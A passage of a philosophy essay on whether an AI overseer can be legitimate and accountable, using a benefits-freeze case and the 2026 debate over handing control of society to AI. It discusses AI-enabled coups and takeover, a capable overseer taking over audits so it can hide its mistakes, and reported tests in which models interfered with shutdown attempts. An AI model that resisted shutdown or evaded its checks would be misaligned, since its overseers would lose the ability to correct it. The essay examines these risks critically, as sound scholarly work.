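In *The Pecking Order* (2023), the philosopher Niko Kolodny argues that many complaints about power are really objections to inferiority, meaning that one person stands below another in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. He thinks domination is the wrong explanation for these complaints. Three neighbours could always gang up on a fourth, and no law can remove that possibility, but this does not make her their slave. On Kolodny's account, a slave can object to being ranked below his master, however unlikely the master is to interfere.

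Kolodny also thinks that several features can make a hierarchy less objectionable: the power belongs to an office, it covers only a few matters, people can escape it, and those who hold it answer to those below them. A caseworker can stop Hallam's payment, but outside the office they are equals, and the caseworker has to wait behind her in the post office queue.

The two accounts can lead to different conclusions about an AI overseer. Sparks and Jayaram's defence of automation, which draws on similar ideals of freedom and equality, relies on a program having no will and no social rank, so it would not cover the new system, which has a will. It is less clear whether the new system could also be Hallam's superior, since Kolodny is concerned with inferiority to another natural person. If any moral agent counts as a person for this purpose, she could object to being ranked below the system. If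 only human beings count, a superintelligent system could control her whole life without making her anyone's inferior, unless some people controlled the system. Pettit would still call her unfree. His answer seems better here, because it is hard to believe that she would have no complaint about her position just because her ruler was not human.

### Domination through a tool

If an AI overseer is only a tool, the people who control it can still use it to dominate others. In *Algorithmic Domination in the Gig Economy* (2022), James Muldoon and Paul Raekstad argue that some algorithms in ride-hailing and food delivery help a company's owners and managers to dominate its workers. In *Machine Learning and Power Relations* (2022), Jonne Maas argues that the power a system's developers and the organisations using it have over people who depend on them is a form of domination, because there is a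 lack of ways to hold those parties to account. Maas recommends outside audits and systems whose decisions people can contest more easily.

By this standard, the agency already dominated Hallam through a system with no will of its own. The director could, without asking anyone, change the level of suspicion that triggered a freeze, and Hallam had no effective way to challenge the freeze for five weeks.

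The same choice between an AI system's will and its controllers' will arises on a much larger scale. Davidson, Finnveden and rosehadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, compare two ways people could lose power. A superhuman AI system with its own goals might seize power for itself, or one controlled by a small group might seize power for that group. They consider coups about as important a risk as AI takeover, but much more neglected.

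*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous writer nonplus (2026), puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. Most of this risk involves a head of government, while routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8%. The figures rest largely on gut estimates with wide ranges, so they are not precise. They also assume that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend, so the risk they describe does not depend on AI systems disobeying.

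An AI system that could refuse to help with a coup would be safer if someone attempted one. This supports giving AI systems some moral agency, but it is a poor argument for making them overseers, because a system does not need power over anyone else to refuse.

### Something to lose, and someone able to take it

Premise 3 concerns whether an overseer can bear a cost. Premise 1 also requires that the overseer be exposed to one, which means that somebody has the right and the power to impose it. Charles I, who ruled England without Parliament from 1629 to 1640, was a moral agent with a great deal to lose, but no ordinary court could try him. When his opponents set up a special court in 1649, he refused to recognise it. They were able to execute him because they had defeated him in a civil war, but this came too late to help people who had objected to his taxes in 1635.

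Exposure to punishment is also not enough to make an overseer legitimate if only the wrong party can punish it. Ibrahim Pasha governed the Ottoman Empire as grand vizier for thirteen years while legally the slave of the sultan, Suleiman, who had him killed in 1536. He was about as exposed to punishment as an official can be, but a farmer with a complaint about him could only petition the sultan. An AI overseer that its developer could delete at any moment might similarly fear the developer and be indifferent to the people it oversees.

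To make an overseer pay for a wrong, somebody has to notice the wrong, prove it and enforce the penalty. Suppose the new payment system has $60,000 that it wants to keep, and an independent auditor has an 80% chance of noticing a deliberate wrongful freeze. If the auditor notices the freeze, the chance of proving the wrong is 75%, and if it is proved, the chance of collecting the $60,000 is 90%. The chance of a penalty is therefore 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 54%, and the system's expected loss from the freeze is $32,400.

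Suppose that a far more capable overseer has the same $60,000, but each of those chances is only 10%. The overseer has the same capacity to bear a cost as before, but the overall chance of a penalty falls to 0.1% and the expected loss to $60. To restore the original expected loss, the penalty would have to be 540 times as large, or $32.4 million, which the overseer does not have.

The three chances would probably fall together because, as Rost argues, most checks on an authority depend on people being able to judge its performance for themselves. A capable overseer could also come to control the checks. If it did its job well, the agency might let it handle complaints, keep the records and eventually draft the audits. It would still be a moral agent with something to lose, but it could hide any mistake it wanted to.

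The agency could guard against this by leaving audits and complaints to people outside its control, and by having the system's authority expire unless the legislature renews it. It would need to do so before the overseer could interfere. Even then, these measures might not work against a system much more capable than the people running them, given that in tests some models have already interfered with attempts to shut them down.

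A conscientious overseer might accept punishment even if no one could force it to. People would be better off with such an overseer than with one that refused punishment. But they would depend on its continuing to accept it, much as a slave depends on his master's kindness.

### The dispute over handover

In late 2026 a public argument began over "handover", the idea that people should put AI systems in control of society. The essayist Scott Alexander defended the idea in October in *Against Against Handover*. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, Alexander distinguishes handover from "successionism", the view that AI should succeed people as rulers of the Earth even at the expense of human interests. Supporters of handover put human interests first, but think that aligned AI systems, meaning ones that share people's goals, may serve those interests best if they are in control. Alexander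 finds this plausible and describes five versions, with names such as "President Claude", "Night Watchman" and "God".

The "God" version goes furthest. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes a passage in which Alexander supposes that people build a godlike AI and determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned. He would then rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, and suggests prompting it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

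Alexander also compares the state to a service provider whose work people may automate. This is close to Raz's view of authority as a service, and it leaves out much of what protects a customer. Automation hardly matters to a household that buys electricity from a fully automated power station, because the household can complain to a regulator or change supplier. In the "God" version, people check the AI before they give it power, but the prompt includes no way for them to question or remove it afterwards. A successful check might show that the AI deserved their confidence, but it would not make the AI accountable for what it did once it had power.

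Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, doubts that anyone could establish that such an AI was benevolent. She also finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or how most people would have consented to it. Her objection applies to the word "our" in Alexander's proposal, since a few researchers might satisfy themselves about an AI that would then rule eight billion people. According to Parekh, she estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them. This estimate is rough, as she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Even if it is accurate, nobody has authorised those people to decide for everyone else.

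Jack Despain Zhou also objects to the happier versions of a future with AI. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Zhou, 2026) describes one in which AI does everything essential and "loving, paternalistic intelligences" look after people. For Pettit, these intelligences would be like the kind master.

One could answer Teslo by holding a referendum. That would be much better than leaving the decision to a few companies. But voters could consent only for themselves, and an irreversible handover would also bind people not yet born. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man who sells himself into slavery gives up the freedom that was the reason for respecting his choices. This objection would be much weaker against a handover that citizens could end at the next election, provided the AI could not ignore the result.

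An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, argues for handing over to AI systems that reflect carefully on philosophy, because they would be more likely to answer important moral questions correctly. In response to the worry that a handover would disenfranchise people, it argues that a future without one may disenfranchise far more beings, since digital minds could end up without political rights. It suggests that giving AI systems basic political rights is one of the most promising forms of handover.

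If AI systems became moral agents whom people could also wrong, they might well have a claim to such rights. But a citizen's right to vote entitles her to share power with everyone else, not to rule them. The difference could shrink quickly in practice, because AI systems that can copy themselves could soon outnumber human voters.

The dispute reached the AI companies in November, when Mills reported that some people inside Anthropic think humanity should in many cases hand authority to superintelligent systems. She linked this view to earlier remarks by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, including his remark that people will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. But she also quoted him as saying that in many cases people will want to stay in charge, even if they make worse decisions.

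Amodei rejected the report the same day. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination (Castro 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Like Estlund, he denies that anyone gains the right to rule just by making better decisions.

Amodei complained that the report had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug, from beginning to end. The distinction is useful, but the payment system does both. It completes a task when it compares employment records with eligibility rules, and it exercises state power when it stops someone's only income as a result. By automating thousands of such tasks, a government could hand over a good deal of its power without deciding to.

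Some people doubt that Amodei sincerely rejects AI handover. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that one can reasonably infer support for handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, disagrees and finds the rejection consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Critics also point to an Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by god in a box", but Mowshowitz dates it to 2023 and doubts that it went through full corporate approval.

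Amodei's rivals have made similar promises. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote that people should not accept one. Amodei accused unnamed competitors of talking about human control without substantially changing what they build. It is fair to judge any of these companies, including his own, by whether it makes such changes. People who might one day live under a company's systems need some way to hold it to its promises, even if its chief executive is sincere.

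Mowshowitz accepts that handover is deeply unwanted, but as far as he can tell, every alternative is either worse or too unstable to last, except for not building superintelligent AI at all. He discusses Boaz Barak's proposal to keep people in control by using AI to monitor other AI, and to keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. This would require a cap on the rate of progress, and Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

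If Mowshowitz is right, handover may be hard to avoid once superintelligent systems exist, but that would not make it legitimate. A town that cannot drive out an armed gang may do best to obey it, but the gang still has no right to give orders. A supporter of handover could reply that legitimacy is partly comparative, as Buchanan and Keohane hold, and that a benevolent AI might have a better claim to rule than any alternative. But the comparison has to include not building such a system, which Mowshowitz himself counts as an alternative. The payment agency has a less drastic alternative, which is to rehire its caseworkers and accept twice as many mistakes.
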